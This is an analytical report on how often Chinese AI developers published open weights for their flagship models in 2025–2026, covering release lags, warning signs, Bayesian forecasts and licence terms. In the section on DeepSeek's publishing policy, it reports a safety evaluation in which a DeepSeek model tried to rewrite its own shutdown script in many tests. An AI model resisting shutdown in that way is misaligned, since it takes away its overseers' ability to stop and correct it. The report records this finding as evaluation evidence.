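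K3 was also a big step up in size. When The Decoder covered V4 Pro's preview in April 2026, V4 Pro was the largest open-weight model available, with 1.6 trillion parameters, well ahead of K2.6. K3 has 2.8 trillion, 4.2 times as many as R1. Its download is only about 2.3 times as large as R1's, because Moonshot stores each weight in fewer bits. Willison gives K3's download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 0.56 bytes per parameter, compared with about one byte for R1.

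### Alibaba

Alibaba's flagships are its Max models, not the Plus models one tier down. The Max tier was hosted-only until August 2026, when Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the downloadable form of Qwen3.8-Max. (A95B means 95 billion active parameters.)

A score of one in four may be a little harsh on Alibaba. It published strong smaller models throughout the period, and one of them could outrank an ageing Max model until the next Max came out. The open Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025, probably did so for several months. Counting it would raise the score to two in five.

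The lag between API access and the release of the weights is less certain for Qwen3.8-Max than for K3. Customers could first use the model through the API on 2 August, and Lv dates the release of the weights to 13 August, 11 days later. DeepLearning.AI instead reports that the weights followed within a week of launch. The 11-day figure looks more reliable because Lv reported the release on the day it happened, but both figures are far below 90 days.

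Alibaba then withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. It opened a limited preview on 11 November and released the model generally on 16 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same total as Qwen3.8-Max. Only one earlier Max model had open weights, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba's best model was downloadable for 95 days, from 13 August until the general release of Qwen4-Max.

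Under the 90-day rule, Qwen4-Max won't count as withheld until 14 February 2027. Alibaba could still publish it, but there is little sign that it will. When Moonshot launched K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, they promised weights by a stated date and kept their promises. Alibaba said in July that it would open Qwen3.8, but for Qwen4 it said only that smaller models would arrive soon, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Some caution is warranted because DeepSeek published the official V4 Pro's weights without any obvious promise beforehand, though DeepSeek, unlike Alibaba, had a record of publishing everything.

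### Z.ai, MiniMax and Meituan

Z.ai has published the weights of all four of its flagships in the table. The exact date for GLM-5.2 is the least well supported because it rests on Tabbit (2026), a secondary summary of a US government assessment. GLM-5.3 launched on 14 August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) found no weights on Hugging Face four days later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says Z.ai released them two weeks after launch, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai used those two weeks for safety testing with outside partners.

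Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every improvement to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 in the same way. A developer could therefore publish a base model once and keep each improved version private, though neither company has done so so far.

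Meituan published LongCat-2.0 on 6 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 50,000 Chinese-made processors. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as V4 Pro's preview, and the two were the largest Chinese models until K3 appeared ten days later.

MiniMax has only one row, though it clearly kept publishing after January 2025. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* listed a MiniMax model among the five most used on the marketplace OpenRouter, all of them Chinese and open-weight. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that MiniMax was also working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as the third quarter. It is unclear whether that model has come out.

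### ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have thinner records. There is no sign that ByteDance has published the weights of a flagship model. It was still adding models to its own products in October 2026, when it put Doubao 2.1 Lite, which is not a flagship, into an office application (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

Tencent has become more open, since one of the five models in the Axios ranking was its own. But the most popular model on a marketplace is often a cheap one, so the ranking doesn't show whether Tencent releases the weights of its best models. The company launched Hunyuan 4 in early November 2026. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, mentions it among recent Chinese launches but doesn't make clear whether anyone can download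 it.

Baidu's Ernie 4.5 is the only model whose classification depends on the length of the grace period. Baidu launched it on 16 March 2025 and published the weights 106 days later, on 30 June. The 90-day rule therefore counts it as a withheld flagship, though a four-month rule would have counted it as open. Baidu's newest model, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, appeared on 12 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The count excludes both this model and Hunyuan 4 until their status is clear.

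### The share published and the typical lag

Each cell gives the number of flagships whose weights were released within 90 days of launch, followed by the number launched. Qwen4-Max counts as unreleased for now.

| Developer | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | July–early Dec 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Moonshot | – | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
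| Z.ai | – | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Alibaba | – | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| MiniMax | 1 of 1 | – | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| Meituan | – | – | – | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Baidu | 0 of 1 | – | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| All | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |

A single launch can move a half-year's figure by 10 to 25 percentage points, so the rise from 75% to 89% isn't evidence of a trend. The overall 84% is probably too high, because closed launches are easier to miss. An open release leaves a dated download page, while a hosted-only model may leave little more than a changed name in a menu. This matters most for the first half of 2026, because the count includes only one of the several hosted-only flagships that appeared that spring. Adding three more would cut that half-year's share from 83% to 56%.

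The total also depends heavily on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release often and account for 14 of the 25 launches. If each developer gets equal weight and ByteDance is added at zero, the average falls to about 66%. That figure better describes how a typical large Chinese developer behaves, while 84% is closer to the likelihood that the next flagship launch will be open, with some allowance for the missing closed models.

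Fifteen launches have exact dates for both the model and its weights. In ten of them the weights came out on launch day, so the median lag is zero, but delays became more common in mid-2026. Of the eight launches before July 2026, only Ernie 4.5 had a lag. Of the seven since then, DeepSeek's two and Meituan's one had none, while Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai took between 11 and 14 days to release their weights. The median for those seven is 11 days.

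### How close the open models came to the frontier

The best open models moved closer to the frontier during 2026. The preview of V4 Pro scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in the spring. K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 in August, although GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters. SemiAnalysis dates GLM-5.3's result to August 18. In late July, Xinhua placed K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

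Evaluators often express the gap as the number of months between an open model's release and that of the earliest leading closed model that performed about as well. The most consistent series comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2025 it rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about 8 months for V4 Pro in May 2026. EconoTimes reported that CAISI found a gap of about 4 months for GLM-5.3 in August. The two evaluations may have used different mixes of tests, so the gap may not have exactly halved.

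Developers tend to estimate a smaller gap. DeepSeek put V4 Pro 3 to 6 months behind, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. The choice of tests could explain part of the difference from CAISI's estimate of 8 months, since developers can pick tests on which their models do well.

Tests of hacking skills support the view that the gap narrowed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 then came closer still on one measure, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. When Anthropic ran the test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 of 410 (14%) for Anthropic's own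 Claude Mythos Preview.

By the autumn, an open model could match the best American models on a particular test but still trail them in everyday use. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in real sessions with users, including whether people confirm that a task is finished, complain, or have to correct the model. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models on Agent Arena but 13th overall, 问舟 reported. Some of the 12 models ahead of it may be versions of one another, so fewer than 12 companies may have been ahead. Still, 17,500 sessions with real users are better evidence of general usefulness than one benchmark that the developer ran itself.

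Qwen4-Max may have opened a second gap, between the best Chinese model and the best one people can download. Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max beat K3.1 Pro in coding tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). If independent tests show the same result, the strongest Chinese coding model in early December 2026 was available only as a hosted service.

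### Models that outsiders can't see

These figures cover only models that the public can use, so a developer can release the weights of every flagship and still keep its best model private.

DeepSeek, for example, designed its newest architecture to scale up to larger models, and in September it referred to a future V4.1 Pro. Its change log, which runs to 13 November, does not list that model. The larger model may be unfinished, DeepSeek may lack the chips to serve it, or the company may be using it internally. The publication record would be eight out of eight in any of these cases.

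The time between releases is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek is keeping its best work private. If it were, its public flagships would probably come out less often or improve more slowly. Its longest gap so far was 144 days, between V3.2 and the V4 preview. By 5 December 2026, only 49 days had passed since the October update of V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek would have to go past 10 March 2027 without a new flagship to exceed that gap, and even then a difficult training run would explain the delay as well as secrecy would.

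## Closed flagships and delayed weights as warning signs

Outsiders can't see the models a developer keeps to itself, so they judge its plans by how it releases the others. Two warning signs (events that analysts think make later withholding more likely) get most of the attention: a flagship offered only as a hosted service, and weights released after the model itself.

A flagship offered only as a hosted service counts as withheld if 90 days pass without a release of its weights. It also suggests that the developer may withhold its next flagship. When weights are delayed, the more immediate concern is that they may never be released. Both signs appeared at several Chinese companies in March and April 2026, and some observers concluded that the period of open releases was ending. By the end of August, Alibaba and Z.ai, the two companies most involved, had each published the weights of a new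 flagship.

### The closures of spring 2026

The first worrying news came on 4 March, when Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, announced his resignation; several core members left too, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026). Lin had been key to Qwen's open releases since 2024. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) hoped that the newly released Qwen 3.5 models wouldn't be the team's "swan song".

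Observers linked the departures to a reorganisation. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* reported that Alibaba was splitting a self-contained team into separate groups by training stage and type of data, which would have shrunk Lin's job. His replacement, Zhou Hao, came from Google DeepMind. A source close to the team gave another explanation in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026), saying that Alibaba sets teams to compete on the same project and that Lin had been competing with the AI scientist Steven Hoi. Neither explanation is about open weights, so the departures were weak evidence of a change in release policy.

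Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted the resignation on 5 March and said the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Later that month, Wu took direct control of a new group that combined Qwen with Alibaba's other AI units.

Z.ai then launched GLM-5-Turbo in mid-March without releasing its weights. The model was a variant of the open GLM-5 tuned for agents, which carry out long chains of steps with software tools. VentureBeat found that it cost almost the same as GLM-5, but only 0.67% of its tool calls failed, compared with 2.33% to 6.41% for GLM-5 at various hosts. Z.ai said the model was closed-source for the time being. It promised to put what it had learned into its next open model, but didn't promise to release Turbo's weights.

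Alibaba then released two hosted-only models, Qwen3.5-Omni on 31 March and Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026) connected them to the company's efforts to earn more from AI. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised open versions of "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". This was more informative than Wu's general reassurance because it implied that the largest models would stay closed.

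By early April the pauses looked coordinated. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six unreleased models from four developers: MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, GLM-5-Turbo, GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. It reported that all four developers had said, in similar terms, that their models needed more work and would be open eventually. It suggested that the cause might be guidance from regulators, a shared conclusion that giving away flagships was no longer worthwhile, or an informal agreement.

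ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the move away from open models to a lack of money and predicted that it would last. By its figures, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

The six models were not all handled the same way. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 on Hugging Face that same month. Alibaba released the weights of a small Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on 17 April, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*, but its larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which appeared three days later, was hosted-only. There is no sign that Z.ai ever published the weights of GLM-5-Turbo, or that Alibaba published those of Qwen3.6-Plus or Qwen3.5-Omni. It is less clear what happened to the other three models, although MiniMax continued to publish weights, including those of a 428-billion-parameter model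 in October, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported.

A general instruction from regulators doesn't fit well with what other developers did. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the day Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, and DeepSeek published V4 four days later. Commercial pressure is a better explanation, but it didn't lead every company to the same decision. Z.ai had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and had a strong reason to show investors more revenue. Yet in June it published GLM-5.2, a model for the same kind of long agent tasks as Turbo. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that this was one day after the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. The restriction had reminded foreign customers that they could lose a hosted model overnight, so it was a good time to offer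 them one they could keep.

### Telling a delay from a change of policy

Weights can be late for ordinary reasons, and each leaves different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished training | The developer isn't selling the model yet | DeepSeek V4 before April 2026 |
| Porting to Chinese chips | The whole launch slips, and a chipmaker announces support when it happens | DeepSeek V4 |
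| Preview before the final version | The developer publishes the preview's weights, or promises those of the final version | V4 Pro |
| Short commercial head start | The developer names a date for the weights, days or weeks away | Kimi K3 |
| Safety testing | The developer says who is testing and when they should finish | GLM-5.3 |
| Change of policy | The model is on general sale, the developer promises only smaller ones, and the next flagship is closed too | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview |

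Checking whether customers can already pay for the model is the most useful way to judge a delay in releasing its weights. If they can, the model is finished enough to sell, so needing more work is a weaker excuse for withholding the weights. Trouble with Chinese chips is also a poor excuse by then, because it can delay a hosted service, but once the service is running, other companies could host the same weights on whatever chips they own.

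The label "preview" doesn't help much in predicting whether a developer will release a model's weights. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 preview on launch day, while Alibaba used the same label for a model whose weights it never released.

The developer's promise is a better guide to whether the weights will be released. Developers that named a date for the weights, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, have kept to it. When a developer promised something other than the model's own weights, as with GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.6-Plus, it doesn't seem to have released them. Alibaba's promise of smaller Qwen4 models fits this pattern. In early December it released the weights of one with 35 billion parameters, the same size as a model it had opened in April, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

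A delay for safety testing can look the same from outside as a delay for a commercial head start, because the developer earns money from the hosted model during testing. Z.ai's safety testing of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights for about as long as Moonshot delayed those of K3 and K3.1 Pro. Which motive was stronger hardly matters for a forecast, as long as the developer releases the weights.

MiniMax's new flagship, M4, is a less certain case. The company launched the 2.74-trillion-parameter model on 3 December 2026 and said it would publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) found no release date or licence for the weights. Even if MiniMax publishes M4, it plans to restrict a separate Cyber edition, which has stronger hacking skills, to approved security researchers.

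### The wait for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, long enough for outsiders to wonder whether it was keeping its best work private. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that regulators had encouraged the company to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1. Training of its next model, then expected to be R2, ran into persistent technical problems, and Huawei engineers working on site couldn't achieve a successful run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

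The Chinese news site 36Kr later published a similar account from company insiders, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to new chips, and its staff disagreed about what to do next. index.vn's summary of the 36Kr report described frequent crashes when many chips worked together and slow communication between them. DeepSeek eventually went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend chips only to run the finished model.

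DeepSeek missed three more expected launch windows in early 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions: the Lunar New Year, late February and early March. It said nothing publicly about timing. It was also under growing pressure to make money. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek had lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others, and began looking for outside investors in mid-April.

An observer in March 2026 could therefore have thought either that DeepSeek was silent because it was struggling to finish a model, or that it had a strong model and was deciding how to charge for it. The second explanation had some support, because a company that needs investors may want a product that only it can sell.

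However, the evidence already favoured the first explanation. DeepSeek wasn't selling V4, and it had published the weights of V3.2 in December, when the wait was well under way. The reported chip trouble would also explain why the whole launch was late, whereas a plan to keep the weights private would not. People who followed the company still expected an open model. Shortly before the launch, the fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP that V4 would be "a highly capable, open source model", in a report carried by TechCentral.ie.

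DeepSeek finally released V4, with its weights, on 24 April. The launch supported the explanation that Huawei's chips had caused the delay, which until then had rested largely on unnamed insiders. Huawei confirmed that day that its Ascend systems could run V4, and DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting its service for V4 Pro. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* quotes an account affiliated with Chinese state television that also tied the delay to Huawei's chips. That claim is weaker evidence, since state media had an interest in presenting a late product as a step towards self-reliance.

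V4 launched late, but its weights came out at the same time, so its release lag was zero. Anyone who treats a late launch and a lag in releasing weights as the same warning sign will get false alarms whenever a difficult training run takes longer than expected.

### Base rates: Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba had never released the weights of a Max model, so keeping Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed in April 2026 was consistent with its existing policy. Machine Herald's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Topping Six Coding Benchmarks* (2026), an article from an automated news site, nevertheless presented the closed model as part of a "strategic pivot".

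Bayes' rule shows how much the developer's record matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has turned against open releases, and the company then launches a flagship without weights. The new odds are:

odds after = odds before × P(closed launch if the company has turned) ÷ P(closed launch if it hasn't)

A company that has turned against open releases will presumably launch its flagship closed, so the probability of a closed launch in that case is about 1. For Alibaba in April 2026, the probability of a closed launch was perhaps 0.95 even if it had not turned against open releases. An observer who had put the chance that it had at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should therefore have raised that estimate only to 10.5% after the launch.

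For DeepSeek, the second probability is far lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. DeepSeek has published the weights of all eight of its flagships, so the rule gives a 1 in 10 chance that the next one is closed. With that figure, a closed launch would raise the observer's 10% to 53%. The 53% is probably too low, because the 1 in 10 already includes the possibility that DeepSeek changes its policy.

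Keeping Qwen3.6-Plus closed was a stronger warning sign than keeping Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed, though the Max model was larger. In February, Lin had explained that the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus was a version of an open model with 397 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-Plus had no open counterpart, so the release pattern had changed in the tier below the flagship.

The biggest surprise in Alibaba's record was that it opened Qwen3.8-Max in August. It then kept Qwen4-Max closed, which suggests that the August release was an exception. Alibaba has opened one of its last five Max models, counting Qwen3.7-Max, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also describes as closed. It isn't clear that Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed because it had pulled ahead of open rivals. Stan reports that in Alibaba's own charts the model scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the open Kimi K3.1's 67.2, though it led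 in other coding tests.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

A first closed flagship from DeepSeek has become easier to imagine. On 3 December 2026 the company published a policy under which the hosted service and the weights need separate approval, so a model that passes for one may fail for the other. The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best open and closed models already available. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

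| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigation, testing without safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented proof of a safety margin below the company's red lines, and the committee's approval |

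DeepSeek tests the weights separately because downloaded copies don't include the filters on its service. A week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

The policy commits DeepSeek to caution but leaves it a lot of discretion. It sets no numerical limits, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. A closed flagship could therefore result from an honest L3 finding or from a commercial decision that DeepSeek describes as one.

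Time would help to distinguish these explanations. Because the tiers are relative, a model drops from L3 to L2 as closed models improve, and to L1 once a rival publishes a stronger model. If DeepSeek still kept the weights private at that point, safety would be a poor explanation. Conversely, if Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba stopped publishing, the strongest open model would stop improving, and more of DeepSeek's new models would face the stricter conditions.

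### Withheld reasoning versions

A developer could also publish an ordinary model and withhold the version it has trained to reason. This would be tempting because the extra training can be cheap relative to its value. By DeepSeek's own figures, turning V3 into R1, the model that made the company famous, cost only about 5% as much as training V3.

None of the developers that publish their flagships has clearly done this. DeepSeek and Moonshot released the weights for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking on launch day. The weights for K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which are further-trained versions of models that were already public, followed within two weeks of launch. GLM-5-Turbo comes closest, since Z.ai took an open model, improved it for a profitable use and kept the new weights private. Alibaba's closed Max models differ because Alibaba withheld the underlying model as well.

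A hosted model can have a different name from the download without being a withheld version. The Qwen3.5-Plus service added search, a tool for running code and a limit of a million input tokens, compared with about 256,000 for the open model. Willison gave both versions his usual test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and got pictures of similar quality. One drawing from each is weak evidence, but comparing them on a proper set of reasoning tests would quickly reveal a withheld version.

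### Hits and false alarms

A sign counts as a hit if the developer withheld the weights of the next flagship it launched within six months, and as a false alarm if it published them. The table covers closed models launched without a promise to release their weights, including three that were not flagships but worried observers in spring 2026.

| Closed model | Next flagship within six months | Result |
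|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, Sept 2025 | None | No score |
| GLM-5-Turbo, Mar 2026 | GLM-5.1, open | False alarm |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, Mar 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, hosted-only | Hit |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, hosted-only | Hit |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Apr 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max, hosted-only | Hit |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, open | False alarm |
| Qwen4-Max, Nov 2026 | None yet | Pending |

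Three hits and two false alarms are only weak evidence that the sign is useful, because all three hits come from Alibaba and two of them share the same outcome. A forecaster who ignored the sign and assumed that Alibaba would keep its next Max model closed would have been right just as often. Alibaba also published Qwen3.8-Max 135 days after launching Qwen3.5-Omni, so anyone who took the spring closures to mean that it would open no flagship within six months was wrong.

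Late weights have a different record:

| Model with late weights | Weights | Next flagship within six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | After 106 days | Unclear | No score |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | GLM-5.2, open | False alarm |
| Kimi K3 | After 11 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open | False alarm |
| Qwen3.8-Max | After 11 days | Qwen4-Max, hosted-only so far | Probable hit |
| GLM-5.3 | After 14 days | None yet | Pending |
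| Kimi K3.1 Pro | After 12 days | None yet | Pending |
| MiniMax M4 | Promised | None yet | Pending |

The delay preceded one probable case of withholding and two open releases, and Alibaba's habits again explain the probable withholding. Delay has nearly always been wrong as a sign that the delayed model itself would be withheld. Developers released the weights of all six models whose outcome is known, and only Ernie 4.5 took more than 90 days. The seventh, M4, will count as withheld if MiniMax hasn't published its weights by 3 March 2027.

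## Licence terms, missing reports and partial releases as warning signs

A developer that publishes a flagship model's weights can still forbid the most profitable uses in the licence, omit the technical report, or leave out abilities that the hosted version has. Any of these could be a step towards closing the model altogether. They could also be a substitute for closing it, because a company that can charge rival hosts, or keep one valuable feature to itself, has less reason to withhold the weights.

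### How the licences changed

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use a model commercially without asking permission, as long as they keep the copyright notice. In *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, Old Zhang's AI Learning treated these licences as the norm for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM over the previous two years, and saw a turn towards restrictions in spring 2026.

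Licences became looser in 2025 before some of them tightened in 2026. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, then switched to MIT with R1. Alibaba also used its own terms for Qwen2.5-72B, set out in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), before it released the largest open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0.

DeepSeek hasn't tightened its terms. The download pages for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and its October update both list the MIT License. Z.ai used standard licences too, at least for GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, according to IntuitionLabs.

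Moonshot AI changed its licence terms in two steps. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, added one condition to the standard text. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2. K2.5 and K2.6 also had modified MIT licences. The K3 licence, posted on Hugging Face, keeps the display rule and adds the separate agreement for large companies that sell access to models.

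Alibaba now uses different licences within one model generation. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the small model as free for commercial use. The flagship has a custom licence with a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that host models or sell coding assistants, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next licence on Qwen's download page is stricter than the flagship's in one respect, because it requires any company that sells model access or an "AI Work Assistant" to get a separate licence, however small the company is.

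| Model | Licence | Who needs permission for commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4 and V4.1 Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Nobody, but very large products must show the name |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | Companies that sell model access, if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
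| Qwen3.8-Max (downloadable version) | Custom | Model hosts and coding-assistant businesses above $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Any company that sells model access or an AI work assistant |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Non-commercial | Every commercial user |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax Community License | Businesses whose products using M3 earn over $20 million a year |

The clauses are a better guide to what a licence allows than its name or a press summary. MiniMax first called the M2.7 licence a "modified MIT license", although it banned unauthorised commercial use. Around the time of the Qwen3.8 release, Forkast described DeepSeek's licence as custom; R1 had come out under MIT more than a year earlier. Anyone tracking changes can compare each new model's licence file with the previous model's and check the file's edit history. In M2.7's case, users found a more generous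 version that MiniMax had replaced about six hours before the public release.

### One company under the K2 and K3 licences

Suppose a cloud company earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month, and has 50,000 customers. It lets them send requests to several open models through an API. Kimi models bring in $2 million of its annual revenue.

The company can sell access to K2 without contacting Moonshot. It doesn't have to display the name, because it is far below both thresholds.

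A company with more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. K2's licence also uses a $20 million threshold but applies it to monthly revenue, which at a steady rate is equivalent to $240 million a year. The K3 test also counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, so a company can exceed the threshold even if it earns only $2 million from Kimi models. Interconnected called K3's threshold "comically low" and noted that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

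The same company could still use K3 to write its own internal software or pass its customers' requests on to Moonshot's own service, because the licence exempts both uses. But it would need the agreement to run its own copy of K3 in a customer support assistant, because the rule covers every other commercial use by a company that sells model access and exceeds the threshold. Moonshot has restricted only the kind of business that competes most directly with its API. K2 remains available on its old terms.

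Companies that host the model may impose further limits on its users. Databricks, a data and AI company, bars customers from using Kimi models or their output to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence lets people modify the model and create derivative works, so users who run a downloaded copy have more freedom in this respect than Databricks customers.

### MiniMax's non-commercial licence

MiniMax made the sharpest change in licence terms. Its earlier M2 models allowed commercial use with attribution, according to nnewstech's *MiniMax Releases M2.7 Model* (2026). M2.7 was one of the unreleased models that worried observers in early April 2026. MiniMax published its weights later that month, but its *Non-Commercial License* (2026) required "prior written authorization" for any commercial use. The licence's definition of commercial use covered paid products that "rely on" the model, as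 well as modified versions.

Personal use remained free, including running the model at home to write code, but the boundary between personal and commercial use was unclear. In a discussion on the model's download page, one user asked whether coding a commercial application with M2.7 required permission. Others worried that a volunteer's bug fix might later end up in commercial software.

Ryan Lee of MiniMax replied in the same discussion that there had been "real internal disagreement" about whether to publish the model at all. Lee had pushed for the release, and called releasing the weights under that licence the best outcome available. This is the most direct evidence from any of these companies that one chose a restrictive licence instead of keeping a model closed. Lee was defending an unpopular decision, but the admission that some colleagues wanted no release did not flatter MiniMax.

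Lee also said that MiniMax targeted commercial hosts because some had served badly compressed or wrongly configured copies, and users blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Several users replied that the company could deal with this by controlling who may use its name. A trademark rule would indeed stop bad copies from carrying the MiniMax name without restricting small businesses that ran the model properly. A ban on all unauthorised commercial use better fits a second aim, making companies negotiate with MiniMax before they earn money from its work.

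MiniMax relaxed the terms for its next model, M3. Under the licence on its download page, businesses need authorisation only if their products using M3 bring in more than $20 million a year. Those below that threshold must send one email notice and display "Built with MiniMax M3". The cloud company in the example above would have needed permission to offer M2.7, but not M3 if its M3 services earned less than $20 million. In a post collected in PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*, Lee attributed the change to feedback from users who had found the M2.7 rule excessive.

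In July 2026, after a claim that developers would move to licensed models, MiniMax said it would keep releasing frontier weights. Both can be true, because a "licensed model" may be one that anyone can download but some businesses must pay to use, which MiniMax had already tried. The term may also mean a model whose weights go only to customers who sign a contract, and only that would count as withholding. MiniMax promised to release weights, not to allow free commercial use. It has kept that promise so far with M3.1 Flash in October, but M4 will be a harder test.

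### Technical reports

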